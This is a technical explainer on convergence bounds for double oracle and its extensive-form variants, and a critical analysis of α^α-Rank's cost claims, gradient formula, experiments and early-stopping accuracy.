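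If both players start with only strategy 0, the best response is 1, which earns 2, whereas 1,023 earns only 1. In round two, both players have 0 and 1 and choose 1, so the best response is 2. In round 500, both choose 499 and the best response is 500. Each player could gain 2 by switching, so the gap is 4 in every round until both players have 1,023. The table compares the two games for k = 10, using the best bounds found so far.

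| Round | Gap in guess-the-string | Gap in the bigger-number game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 39 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 199 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 1,023 | 0.004 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 2,047 | 0 | finished |

An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 rounds would have a strategy, 999, that loses to all 24 numbers above it. The bounds would still be 4 apart, so the experimenter could tell that the method had not converged.

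Starting from random numbers reduces the average number of rounds only by a constant factor. The largest number in either restricted set rises by at most one per round, and the larger of two random starting numbers averages about 682. The search therefore needs at least 342 rounds on average, about a third of 2^k.

The rules are short because the players write their numbers in binary, one bit at a time, without seeing each other's bits. At each step, the state only has to record whether the numbers are equal so far or, if the final difference could still be exactly one, which player is ahead. This takes 28 states for k = 10 and 88 states for k = 30. With k = 30, the search would need about 358 million rounds on average from a random start.

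### Starting points and ties

In the bigger-number game, the restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique in every round, so a better rule for breaking ties would not reduce the number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm prove exponential lower bounds for three other games, but there they assume that at least some ties are broken in the worst possible way. In the table, "none" means the result holds however ties are broken.

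| Game | Type | Strategies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Assumed start | Assumed choice of restricted equilibrium | Assumed choice of best response | Slow for any tolerance below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-the-string | zero-sum, players see all moves | 2^k | none | none | none | order of 2^−k |
| Bigger number | zero-sum, hidden moves | 1 | random | none | none | a constant |
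| Bigger number without the bonus | zero-sum, players see all moves | 1 | random | none | worst case | 2 |
| Incrementing | general-sum, hidden moves, tree | 1 | worst case | worst case | none | order of 1/k |
| Matching pennies in one of k rooms | zero-sum, players see all moves, tree | 2 | worst case | worst case | worst case | 2/k |

Without the bonus for winning by exactly one, every larger number is an equally good response. An oracle that always returned the next number up would still take about 1,000 rounds when k = 10. An oracle that picked at random among the winning numbers would skip about half of the remaining numbers each time and need only about ten rounds.

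In the incrementing game, a player whose number is exactly one higher than the other's gains a little, and the other player loses more. Equal numbers score 0, and both players lose in all other cases. Again, the players can move up only one step at a time.

In the last game, chance puts the players in one of k rooms, and each picks 0 or 1. In the first room, player 1 wins if the picks match. In the others, player 2 wins only if player 1 picks 0 and player 2 picks 1. Player 1 should pick at random in the first room and always pick 1 elsewhere. With k = 10, the worst choices of best responses keep the gap at 0.2 for 512 rounds, because player 2 keeps adding strategies that are no better than the current one. Adding a best response only if it gains at least some fixed amount prevents this, but doesn't remove the lower bounds for the other four games.

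In a tree game, each position can be reached by only one sequence of moves. Double oracle takes many rounds in the table's two tree games only with a bad starting point and unlucky ties. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether it can take exponentially many rounds in a tree game without such assumptions.

### Results since 2024

Double oracle can still need many rounds if it computes best responses to a mixture other than the restricted game's equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, consider every rule that chooses the mixture from the restricted game's payoffs alone, such as its equilibrium, the equal mixture or the α-Rank distribution. They prove that for any such rule, any starting strategy and any N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or does so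 only after at least N − 1 additions. Such a rule chooses the same mixture whatever the payoffs outside the restricted game are, so those payoffs can be set to keep the equilibrium outside it.

The hard games can have small equilibria. For any odd number S up to N, Zhang, Yang and their co-authors construct a hard game with an equilibrium of S strategies, where another rule for adding strategies would need at most S + 2 additions. With N = 1,024 and S = 1, that is 3 additions instead of 1,023. But the faster rule is specific to the game and uses payoffs from the full table, which the search is supposed to avoid computing. Methods such as Online Double Oracle and *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) aim to converge faster in practice.

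A stronger assumption about the game can give a better guarantee. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that each player has a small, unknown set of r good strategies among N, and that every good strategy earns more than every other strategy whatever the opponent does. The motivating example is debate between AI systems, where a strategy is a whole argument and most strings of words are not sensible arguments. Under this assumption, a best response is always a good strategy, so adding best responses never brings a bad strategy into the restricted set. The running time of each step of the paper's algorithm doesn't depend on N, and the algorithm's error bound depends on r rather than N.

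The bigger-number game fails this assumption, because 1,023 earns less against 0 than 1 does. So a game can have an equilibrium with few strategies without having a small set of strategies that are always better. Buzaglo and colleagues also need an oracle that adds random noise to the payoffs before it picks the best strategy. They cite a proof by Hazan and Koren that ordinary best-response oracles cannot by themselves remove the dependence on N.

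### Adding moves instead of whole strategies

Plain double oracle treats a strategy as a single object, even if it consists of many separate decisions. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the drawback with a small game. Player 1 chooses one of two copies of rock-paper-scissors, both players see the choice, and they play that copy. Player 2 needs a plan for both copies, such as "rock in the first, paper in the second", which makes nine plans. McAleer and colleagues ran double oracle with exact best responses from 150 random starting points, and in 122 of these runs player 2 ended with all nine plans. With ten copies, player 2 would have only ten decisions with three options each, but 3^10 = 59,049 plans.

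XDO, short for extensive-form double oracle, restricts the options at each decision. It works with information states. An information state consists of everything a player has seen and done so far, such as the player's own card and the bets in a hand of poker. Each round has four steps:

1. At every information state, allow only the moves that some strategy found so far would make there.
2. Solve this restricted game approximately, letting the players randomise separately at each information state.
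3. Compute each player's best response in the full game.
4. Stop if neither player gains more than the tolerance. Otherwise add both best responses.

If a best response does better than the restricted solution, it must make a move that the restricted game did not allow. This move lets the player reach at least one new information state. The number of rounds is therefore at most the total number of information states of both players, including those at the end of the game. For plain double oracle, the limit is the number of complete plans, which is the product of the numbers of options at all the decisions.

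The difference shows in a game where chance picks one of k matching games, each with n options. Player 1 wins n − 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. With k = 10 and n = 3, the general limits on the number of rounds are 118,098 for plain double oracle and 80 for XDO. XDO needs at most 6 rounds here because it adds moves in all ten matching games at once.

The 118,098 rounds are only an upper limit, and plain double oracle may never need that many. The lower bound that McAleer and colleagues prove is much smaller. If the payoffs change slightly from one matching game to the next, plain double oracle may need at least k(n − 1) + 1 = 21 rounds. A mixture of 21 plans can reproduce any way of randomising in the ten games. An equilibrium therefore needs at most 21 plans, so if the search takes thousands of rounds here, it is because it adds the wrong ones.

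In Leduc poker, a small benchmark game, XDO reached an exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds that plain double oracle needed. It was less exploitable after 7 rounds than plain double oracle was after 150. Some of this difference may come from noise, because McAleer and colleagues estimated the payoffs for plain double oracle from 100 games per pair of strategies.

### Sequences and unfinished plans

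Bošanský and colleagues' sequence-form double oracle also adds moves at individual decisions, but only the moves along the best response's path. This makes the restricted game smaller than XDO's, but it may also leave a position where the player to move has no allowed move, although the full game continues from there.

The algorithm therefore gives each player a default plan, such as "take the first legal move". It values an unfinished position as if the player to move followed the default plan and the opponent responded as well as possible. This value never overstates what the player to move can get, because that player can always use the default plan. If a better continuation exists and would change the result, a best response will find it.

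Bošanský and colleagues give an example in which valuing a position wrongly could make the search stop at a wrong answer. The position is worth −2 or −3 to the player to move, depending on the continuation. If the algorithm valued it at zero, this player would overrate it, and the best responses would never lead there to correct the mistake. They prove that with the right values, the search stops at an exact equilibrium. Each enlargement adds at least one sequence, so there are at most as many enlargements as sequences, and the number of sequences grows only linearly with the size of the game tree.

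### Fewer rounds, longer rounds

Even with a limit on rounds, the total computation depends on how much work each round takes. XDO solves its restricted games by regret minimisation, which plays through the game repeatedly and shifts probability towards moves that would have done better. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes, so halving the error takes four times as many passes.

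Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*, analyse a version of XDO that halves its tolerance each time it enlarges the restricted game. After ten enlargements, the number of passes per round has grown by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The total computation can therefore be exponential in the number of restricted games, even though the number of rounds is modest. McAleer and colleagues cut the tolerance by only 2% per round in their experiments. By the same arithmetic, the passes per round then grow by only about 50% over ten rounds.

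The amount of computation becomes polynomial if the algorithm looks for new moves without waiting for an accurate solution. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) describes a method that computes best responses after a fixed number of passes. Tang and colleagues adjust this number as the restricted game grows, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

### What the game has to look like

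To use sequence-form double oracle or XDO, the experimenter must know which positions a player can tell apart and which moves are legal in each, and must be able to forbid some of those moves. Players must also have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have seen and done.

The upper bounds on rounds are polynomial in the size of the game tree, which can be much larger than the description of the game's rules. In the bigger-number game, different sequences of moves can lead to the same state, but the tree has a separate position for each sequence. For k = 10, the 28 states become 3,049 positions, and each further bit roughly doubles the number of positions. A bound that is polynomial in the size of this tree is therefore exponential in k, so it doesn't contradict the lower bound.

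In a payoff table of trained policies, each player moves once, by choosing a policy. Restricting the moves is therefore the same as restricting the strategies, and XDO becomes plain double oracle. McAleer and colleagues also describe a neural version of XDO that chooses among the trained policies again at every information state. This version requires running the policies move by move, and it evaluates a new policy assembled from the old ones. An experimenter who wants to rank the policies as they are has only plain double oracle and its weaker limit on the number of rounds.

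## How does α^α-Rank rank joint strategies without the full payoff table?

α^α-Rank estimates α-Rank's stationary distribution from random samples of the payoff table, and an optional search modelled on double oracle leaves many strategies out of the calculation. α-Rank itself covers any number of players and general-sum payoffs, but it needs the whole table. Plain double oracle can search a large set of trained policies, but its bounds apply only to two-player zero-sum games. Yang and colleagues at Huawei presented α^α-Rank at a 2020 conference, along with a sharp criticism of α-Rank's computational demands.

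### Is α-Rank tractable?

Omidshafiei and colleagues call α-Rank tractable because they measure its running time against the number of joint strategies rather than the number of policies. When Yang and colleagues objected, the α-Rank researchers replied that the input could be the payoff table.

Yang and colleagues compare this reply to a trick with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Given a list of all possible trips, a computer could find the shortest in time proportional to the list's length, but nobody would call the problem tractable, because the list is exponentially long. However, game theorists routinely measure running time against the size of the payoff table, and a meta-game's table contains measurements that nobody can calculate from a list of policies.

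Yang and colleagues also conjecture that finding the top-ranked joint strategy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They reason that checking a proposed answer seems to require ranking all the joint strategies. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a problem can have solutions that are hard to check without being NP-hard.

The conjecture is nevertheless true if a short program computes the payoffs. Suppose all players receive the same payoff u. α-Rank's random walk is then ρ(Δ)/ρ(−Δ) = e^((m−1)αΔ) times as likely to move from a joint strategy to a neighbour that pays Δ more as to make the reverse move. In the long run, the walk therefore spends time at each joint strategy s in proportion to e^((m−1)αu(s)).

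Any logical formula with N true-or-false variables can be turned into a game with N players. Each player sets one variable, and everyone receives 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 otherwise. Any joint strategy that makes the formula true outranks all those that don't. A fast way to find the top-ranked joint strategy would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the formula can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. Unless NP-hard problems like this one have fast solutions, every method, including α^α-Rank, must be slow or wrong on some games.

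### The trillion-dollar estimate

To avoid arguing about definitions, Yang and colleagues also express α-Rank's cost in dollars. They assume that the payoff table is free and price only the next step, computing the probabilities of the random walk's moves. They count 10 · k^N · N(k − 1) arithmetic operations for this step. They use the price of an Nvidia K80 graphics processor, which performs at most 5.6 trillion operations per second and rents for $0.90 an hour. They conclude that 20 agents with 8 strategies each would require about a trillion dollars, which they describe as the world's total hardware budget.

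The paper's own figures give a much lower cost. There are 8^20, or 1.15 × 10^18, joint strategies with 140 neighbours each, which gives 1.6 × 10^21 operations. One processor would need about 80,000 hours, or nine years, and would cost about $72,000. The published estimate is too high by a factor of about 14 million. The table applies the same formula to other sizes and adds the space needed to store the non-zero probabilities at four bytes each.

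| Players | Strategies each | Joint strategies | Cost of computing the probabilities | Space to store them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 33.6 million | under 1 cent | 3.5 gigabytes |
| 5 | 30 | 24.3 million | under 1 cent | 14 gigabytes |
| 20 | 8 | 1.15 × 10^18 | $72,000 | 650 exabytes |
| 28 | 8 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $1.7 trillion | 15 billion exabytes |

Yang and colleagues note that their estimate omits storage and the final solving step. Including the solving step would not close the gap. The power method multiplies a starting vector by the matrix of move probabilities until the vector stops changing, and a thousand multiplications would add about $14 million for the 20 players. A general eigenvalue routine that does not take advantage of the matrix's zeros would cost far more than a trillion dollars, but it is unnecessary because the matrix is almost entirely zeros.

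Even so, α-Rank cannot rank these 20 players. The probabilities would take up 650 million one-terabyte disks, and the payoff table, which the estimate leaves out, would take up another 92 million. If each joint strategy needed only one game lasting one second, a single machine would take 37 billion years to fill the table.

Yang and colleagues also estimate the cost of computing the payoff tables for the experiments in the α-Rank paper. For seven joint strategies of the Go program AlphaZero, they give $207 million and 1.9 million days on one processor, but at $0.90 an hour that much time would cost $41 million. They derived the operation counts behind these estimates from how long the developers trained the networks, or from the forward and backward passes involved. Backward passes occur only in training, so the estimates are closer to the cost of training the programs than of playing matches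 between finished ones.

### The ranking as a least-squares problem

α^α-Rank never stores the matrix of move probabilities. It treats the stationary distribution as the solution of an optimisation problem and works on a small part of that problem at a time.

Let n be the number of joint strategies in the game and x a list of n numbers, one for each joint strategy's share of the walk's time. In the long run, the walk must arrive at each joint strategy as often as it leaves. For joint strategy i, the difference between arrivals and departures is a weighted sum of the shares, b_i · x, where the weights b_i come from the move probabilities into and out of i. The stationary distribution makes all n differences zero, so it minimises

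(1/n) Σ_i (b_i · x)²

subject to two conditions: no share is negative, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a game has only two joint strategies, A and B, and the walk moves from A to B with probability 0.5 and from B to A with probability 0.1. If the walk is at A with probability x_A and at B with probability x_B, one step changes the probability of A by −0.5x_A + 0.1x_B and the probability of B by the opposite amount. Both changes are zero when x_B is five times x_A, so the stationary distribution is 1/6 for A and 5/6 for B.

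An iterative method may have to update the whole list after each step to keep the shares adding up to exactly 1. Yang and colleagues instead allow the total to be anywhere within δ of 1, with δ usually 0.1. In the example, 0.16 and 0.80 add up to 0.96 but also make both differences zero, and dividing both by 0.96 gives 1/6 and 5/6 again. This works in general because multiplying all the shares by the same number multiplies every difference by that number, so differences of zero stay zero. Some condition on the total is still necessary, since setting every share to zero would also make all the differences zero.

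Two penalty terms, called logarithmic barriers, replace the remaining conditions. The full objective is

(1/n) Σ_i (b_i · x)² − λ log(δ² − (Σ_i x_i − 1)²) − (λ/n) Σ_i log x_i.

The second term grows without limit as the total approaches 1 − δ or 1 + δ, and the third does so as any share approaches zero. A method that starts inside these limits and takes small enough steps will therefore stay inside them without having to check them separately.

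The barriers also distort the answer, because the third term pulls the shares toward equality. In the two-strategy example, with the total kept at 1, λ = 0.5 gives A 41% and B 59%, and λ = 0.01 gives 19% and 81%. The true answer is 17% and 83%. The algorithm therefore shrinks λ after each step. In most of the experiments, λ starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1% per step.

### One joint strategy per step

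An ordinary descent method would compute all n differences at every step. α^α-Rank instead picks one joint strategy i at random, computes only b_i, and moves x a short distance against the gradient of that part of the objective, which is

2(b_i · x) b_i + [2λ(Σ_j x_j − 1) / (δ² − (Σ_j x_j − 1)²)] · 1 − (λ/n)(1/x_1, …, 1/x_n),

where 1 stands for a list of n ones. On average over the random choice of i, this equals the gradient of the full objective.

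Yang and colleagues print a different gradient formula. Its first term is 2(b_i · 1) b_i, which adds up the weights in b_i without multiplying them by the current shares. In the two-strategy example, the correct term is (0.2, −0.04) when the shares are equal, so the step takes share from A and gives some to B. The correct term is zero when A has 1/6 and B has 5/6. The printed term is (0.4, −0.08) at all shares, including the correct ones, so it would keep taking share from A until the barrier stopped it. In this example the printed version would still put B first, but with the wrong shares.

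The printed step probabilities are also reversed, because the probability of moving from one strategy to another contains the chance that the old strategy invades the new one. Yang and colleagues report that their results match α-Rank's on small games, which suggests that the errors are in the text, not the code. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to correct both.

Computing b_i requires the payoffs of joint strategy i and its N(k − 1) neighbours. With five players and 30 policies each, one step looks up 146 of the payoff table's 24.3 million entries. The experimenter can play those matches as they are needed.

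Whether this saves any matches depends on the number of steps. A game with five players and five policies each has 3,125 joint strategies, and each step looks up 21 of them. After 200 steps, the algorithm has looked up about 74% of the table. After 2,000, it has almost certainly looked up all of it, so in a game of this size sampling reduces memory use but not the number of matches.

The list x still has one entry for each joint strategy, and in the 20-player example it alone would take 4.6 exabytes. Yang and colleagues store it more compactly by using the fact that all shares start at 1/n. Until a sampled b_i affects a share, only the barrier terms change it, and they change all such shares equally. The computer can therefore store one default value for these shares and list only the exceptions. The number of exceptions grows with every step, up to the full length of the list.

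In a preprint, Yang and colleagues concluded that α^α-Rank reduces time and memory exponentially, because the number of steps depends on the precision the experimenter asks for and not on the number of joint strategies. In the conference paper, however, they claim no theoretical improvement in running time and describe the worst case as similar to α-Rank's.

### The oracle loop

Sampling can't remove joint strategies from the game, so Yang and colleagues add a search over restricted sets and call the result α^α-Oracle. It works as follows:

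1. Draw a random subset of each player's strategies.
2. Run the sampled descent on the restricted game, starting from equal shares, and take the joint strategy with the largest share.
3. For each player, try every strategy in the full pool while the others keep to that joint strategy, and add the best one to the player's restricted set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no player gains a new strategy.

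The algorithm then restarts from other random subsets, as many times as the experimenter chooses. It takes the top-ranked joint strategy from each run and returns the one that performs best. The restarts are a precaution, because Muller and colleagues had found that an oracle search can miss the top-ranked strategies after a bad start.

The description leaves some details to the programmer. As printed, the loop runs only while the restricted sets keep changing and the round counter is at least 1. The counter starts at 0, so a program that followed this literally would never enter the loop. Yang and colleagues also don't define "best-performing". A programmer can't compare runs by the walk's shares, because a joint strategy that is alone in its restricted game has a share of 100%, however poor it is.

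In double oracle, a player responds to the opponent's randomised equilibrium strategy, so a scan tries each candidate against many opposing strategies. In α^α-Rank, each player responds to one joint strategy, and with N players and k policies each, the scan covers N(k − 1) single-player changes. With five players and 30 policies each, that is 145 changes per round.

The restricted game takes much more computation. The table shows what each round involves for five players with 30 policies when all restricted sets are the same size.

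| Policies per player in the restricted set | Joint strategies in the restricted game | Changes that lead outside it | Both together, as a share of all 24.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 145 | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 243 | 135 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 125 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3,200,000 | 50 | 13% |
| 30 | 24,300,000 | 0 | 100% |

In the two-player example with 1,000 strategies each, the scans accounted for 58,200 of the 59,100 entries. With five players, almost all of the entries come from the restricted game once it has more than a few policies per player. The search therefore saves matches only if it ends while the restricted sets are small. Each round before the last adds at least one policy, so a search that starts with one policy per player ends after at most 146 rounds, but by then it may have added every policy.

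The sampled descent can also leave parts of a large restricted game unplayed. With ten policies per player, each step looks up 46 joint strategies, so 200 steps cover at most 9,200 of the 100,000. The remaining 90,800 or more keep the same default value, so the method ranks them as equal.

The loop's stopping test is also weaker than the gap in double oracle. The loop ends when each player's best response to the top-ranked joint strategy is already in that player's restricted set, even if the player uses a different strategy in the joint strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the search stops once both players have all three options, although the game has no equilibrium without randomisation. This is reasonable for α-Rank, which doesn't look for equilibria, but the test gives no bound on how far the restricted ranking is from the full one. Yang and colleagues don't prove that the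 loop converges and leave this to future work.

### Small games and random matrices

Yang and colleagues ran all experiments on one computer with a ten-core processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. Each run began with 100 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, then switched to Adam, a variant that adapts the step sizes. They used the following settings.

| Experiment | Joint strategies | Population size m | α | Maximum number of steps |
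|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small games | 3 or 4 | 50 | 0.0001 to 100 | 1,000 |
| Random matrices | 10,000 at the size quoted below | none | none | 1,000 |
| Highway, sampling only | 3,125 | 40 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Highway, with oracles | 3,125 | 40 | 1 | 200 per round |
| Magnetic spins | 33,554,432 | 40 | varied with temperature; the settings list gives 90 | 4,000 |

The small games test whether the sampled descent agrees with α-Rank. At large α, it gave the same results as α-Rank for the concert game and for rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. It also agreed with α-Rank in the prisoner's dilemma, where it put all the mass on mutual defection. In that game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. None of these tests used the oracle loop.

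Yang and colleagues measured speed on random matrices that stand in for the matrix of move probabilities. These matrices don't come from any game, so the number of players and strategies plays no role. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, they report that α^α-Rank was 1,000 times faster than the α-Rank program in OpenSpiel, a DeepMind library of games and algorithms, and used half the memory. In this test they stopped α^α-Rank when the length of the gradient fell below 0.01, a much looser threshold than the billionth they used in most of their other experiments.

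The comparison also depends on a slow baseline. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) write in *OpenSpiel* that the library provides reference code to learn from and build on, and that it is not fully optimised for speed. According to Yang and colleagues, its α-Rank program uses a general eigenvalue decomposition, which takes on the order of n³, or 10^12, operations here. One matrix-vector multiplication in the power method takes about 200 million, so 5,000 of them would take the same number of operations. If the matrix entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled so that each row adds up to 1, each multiplication shrinks the error by a factor of more than 100, and a handful would be enough. Yang and colleagues discuss the power method but do not list it among the baselines for this test.

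### Five cars on a highway

In the highway experiment, the five controlled cars, with five policies each, share a simulated road with other traffic. Yang and colleagues trained each policy with a different reward, using value iteration, a standard planning method.

| Policy | Training reward for a collision | Training reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | −2 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous 1 | 10 | 10 |
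| Dangerous 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Dangerous 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Dangerous 4 | 40 | 10 |

The payoffs in the ranking use the rational driver's rewards for every car. These rewards penalize crashes, which the four dangerous policies had learned to seek. Yang and colleagues therefore knew beforehand that five rational drivers should rank first. They averaged the payoffs for each joint strategy over 200 test drives, so the full table takes 625,000 drives.

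Over 1,000 random seeds, sampled descent converged to five rational drivers both with and without oracles, and it got there sooner with them. Yang and colleagues attribute the speedup to the oracles, which spare the method from exploring dangerous drivers. They also report 10,000 times fewer iterations than α-Rank with the power method, but acknowledge that α-Rank can handle a game of this size. Solving for 3,125 shares directly takes about 20 billion operations, which a modern processor can do in under a second, so simulating the drives takes most of the computing time. Yang and colleagues count gradient steps, not drives, so we can't tell from this result how many drives the oracles saved.

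The experiment is also an easy test for the oracle loop, because a rational driver probably earns more than a dangerous one whatever the other four cars do. If so, the first scan adds the rational policy for every car, even if the ranking step has picked an arbitrary joint strategy to respond to. The ranking step then only has to place the joint strategy of five rational drivers first in a restricted game that already contains it.

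### Twenty-five magnetic spins

The largest experiment uses the Ising model, a physical model of magnetism in which spins point up or down and neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. At low temperatures most spins align, and at high temperatures they are disordered. Yang and colleagues treat each spin in a five-by-five grid as a player, which gives 2^25 joint strategies. A spin's payoff is higher when it agrees with its neighbours and with any outside magnetic field. The experiment sets α to 1 divided by the temperature, so payoffs matter less as the temperature rises.

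The α^α-Rank paper reports running α^α-Oracle at many temperatures and measuring how aligned the spins were in the top-ranked joint strategy. The measure was the difference between the numbers of up and down spins, divided by 25. The paper compares the results with those of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method that visits each arrangement of spins about as often as the physics predicts. Both methods showed the change from order to disorder at the same temperature.

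Yang and colleagues say that this game is far beyond what α-Rank can do on one machine, which is true if the program stores the zeros in its matrix, because that would take several petabytes. The 872 million non-zero probabilities take about 7 gigabytes with their positions, and the computer had 64 gigabytes, so a sparse version of α-Rank would have fitted in memory, although it might have needed very many multiplications. Filling the payoff table takes little computation here, because a formula gives the payoffs and no matches have to be played.

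The agreement with the simulation is also not evidence that α^α-Oracle found α-Rank's top-ranked joint strategy. When one spin flips, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a quantity Φ. Φ is the total effect of the outside field on all spins, plus half the coupling strength for each pair of neighbours that agree, minus half for each pair that disagree. The argument for players with identical payoffs therefore applies here too, and the walk spends time at each arrangement in proportion to e^((m−1)αΦ). So α-Rank ranks the arrangement with the highest Φ first at every positive α, and hence at every temperature. If the field is uniform or absent, all 25 spins point the same way in that arrangement.

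An exact α-Rank calculation would rank perfect alignment first even when the simulation shows disorder, so the disorder that Yang and colleagues found at high temperatures must come from the approximate solution or the restricted search. At small α the shares are nearly equal, so which entry is largest in an approximate solution is probably close to arbitrary.

Unlike its top entry, the full stationary distribution reproduces the physics. Without an outside field, it equals the model's distribution at a temperature of 2/((m − 1)α). With m = 40, that is about 0.05/α, roughly a twentieth of the temperature that Yang and colleagues assigned to each α. Sampling arrangements from this distribution would show the change from order to disorder, but at a different α than in their comparison.

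## How accurate is α^α-Rank when it stops early?

Yang and colleagues list early stopping at a required precision as an advantage of α^α-Rank. The program can stop at three points, each with its own test.

| Test | The program stops when | What this establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the gradient in the sampled descent is shorter than a threshold, or the steps run out | if the gradient is short, the shares nearly minimise the penalised objective | how far the shares are from the stationary distribution |
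| Oracle | every player's best response to the top-ranked joint strategy is already in the restricted set | no excluded strategy is a better reply to that joint strategy | the replies to all the other joint strategies |
| Restarts | it has made the chosen number of random starts | the results of those starts | where other starts would lead |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the gap bounds the error in the game's value. None of these tests gives such a bound. Only the gradient test involves a precision, and it measures how well the shares satisfy an equation, not how close they are to its solution.

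### Small residuals and large errors

The descent is meant to balance the walk's arrivals and departures at every joint strategy. The residual is the square root of the sum of the squares of the remaining differences. Among lists of numbers, one per joint strategy, that add up to 1, only the stationary distribution has a residual of zero, but a list can have a tiny residual and still be far from the stationary distribution.

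Suppose a walk moves between two states, leaving A with probability 0.0001 per step and B with probability 0.0009. It spends 90% of its time at A and 10% at B. If we guess that it spends half its time at each, A gains 0.5 × 0.0009 and loses 0.5 × 0.0001 per step, a net gain of 0.0004, and B loses the same amount. The residual is about 0.0006, although both shares are wrong by 40 percentage points.

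Without the penalty terms, the gradient at this guess has a length of about 7 × 10^−7. This is below the threshold of 0.01 that Yang and colleagues used for random matrices, but above the threshold of 10^−9 that they used in most other experiments. If both probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the stationary distribution would be the same, but the gradient's length would shrink to about 7 × 10^−11, which is below both thresholds.

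### Why large α makes this worse

Large values of α produce such slow walks. Rowland and colleagues point out that α-Rank's ranking corresponds to the sink components only in the limit of infinite α. The larger α is, the more rarely the walk leaves a sink. If a game has several sinks, their shares depend on the ratios between the tiny probabilities of leaving them.

In one coordination game, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 0.9 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The walk can leave a matching outcome only through a move that lowers a player's payoff by 0.9 or 1. The table gives the results for populations of 50, along with the residual of a guess that splits the walk's time evenly between the two matching outcomes.

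| α | True share of "both choose A" | Chance of leaving "both choose A" in one step | Residual of the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 7 × 10^−4 | 9 × 10^−4 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 1 × 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−5 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 9 × 10^−12 | 6 × 10^−11 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 3 × 10^−22 | 3 × 10^−20 |

As α rises, the even split gets further from the correct split while its residual falls towards zero. At α = 1, the chance of staying in a matching outcome is 1 − 3 × 10^−22, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. A program that stores this chance therefore treats both matching outcomes as impossible to leave. Every split between them then has a residual of zero, so the residual can't be used to tell the even split from the correct one.

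This also weakens one of the checks on small games, in which α^α-Rank agreed with α-Rank on the concert game. Both gave half the mass to each of the two outcomes in which the friends go together. But the descent starts from equal shares and the two outcomes are symmetric, so it would probably produce an even split even if the residual carried no information about how often the walk moves between them.

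Yang and colleagues also implemented the version of α-Rank with infinite α, in which a worse move has a small fixed probability. They set this noise term to 0.01, so the walk leaves a sink made up of one joint strategy in about 1% of steps. This makes the walk much faster, unless it has to make several worse moves in a row. If it needs three, the chance of escape is on the order of one in a million. The noise also changes the answer, because the fixed probability ignores how much a worse move reduces the payoff. In the coordination game, this version gives the two matching outcomes equal shares, whereas the ordinary version at α = 1 gives one of them 99.3%.

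### From a residual to an error bound

A residual does limit the error if we know how slow the walk is. Let x be a list of shares that add up to 1, let π be the stationary distribution, and let R be the sum of the absolute differences between arrivals and departures under x. Then

Σ_i |x_i − π_i| ≤ κR,

where κ is the condition number of the chain, the largest factor by which it can magnify a residual into an error. For two states, κ is 1 divided by the sum of the two leaving probabilities. In the example it is 1,000, R is 0.0008 and the total error is 0.8, so the bound is exact.

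Condition numbers usually serve to bound how far a Markov chain's stationary distribution moves when its step probabilities change. They also apply to approximate answers, because an approximate stationary distribution for one chain is the exact one for another. For example, an even split is the exact stationary distribution of a walk that leaves each state with probability 0.0005, and each of that walk's probabilities differs from the original's by only 0.0004. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) compares bounds of this kind and examines how they behave as the chain grows.

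A ranking needs bounds on individual shares, the subject of *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014). One useful bound depends on travel times. Let M_j be the average number of steps the walk takes to reach joint strategy j from the worst starting point. Then

|x_j − π_j| / π_j ≤ ½ R M_j.

In the two-state example, the walk takes about 1,111 steps to reach A from B and 10,000 steps to reach B from A. The bound allows a relative error of 44% for A and 400% for B, and the even split has exactly these errors.

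In the coordination game at α = 1, the walk takes about 5 × 10^19 steps to get from "both choose B" to "both choose A". R would have to be below about 4 × 10^−21 to guarantee the share of "both choose A" to within 10%. α^α-Rank computes neither κ nor these travel times. Finding the travel times requires solving a system of equations as large as the one for the stationary distribution, so an experimenter who could compute them could also compute the exact answer.

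### Thresholds and the size of the game

The gradient also shrinks as the number of joint strategies grows, whether or not the answer improves. At the start, all n shares equal 1/n, so the length of the list is 1/√n. In an α-Rank chain, the matrix that turns shares into differences can stretch a list by a factor of at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4. Without the penalty terms, the gradient is 2/n times the result of applying this matrix and then its transpose to the shares. Its length at the start is therefore at most

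(2/n) × (1 + √2)² × 1/√n, or about 12 n^(−1.5).

| Joint strategies (n) | Largest possible gradient at equal shares, without penalties |
|---|---|
| 3,125 | 7 × 10^−5 |
| 10,000 | 1 × 10^−5 |
| 24.3 million | 1 × 10^−10 |
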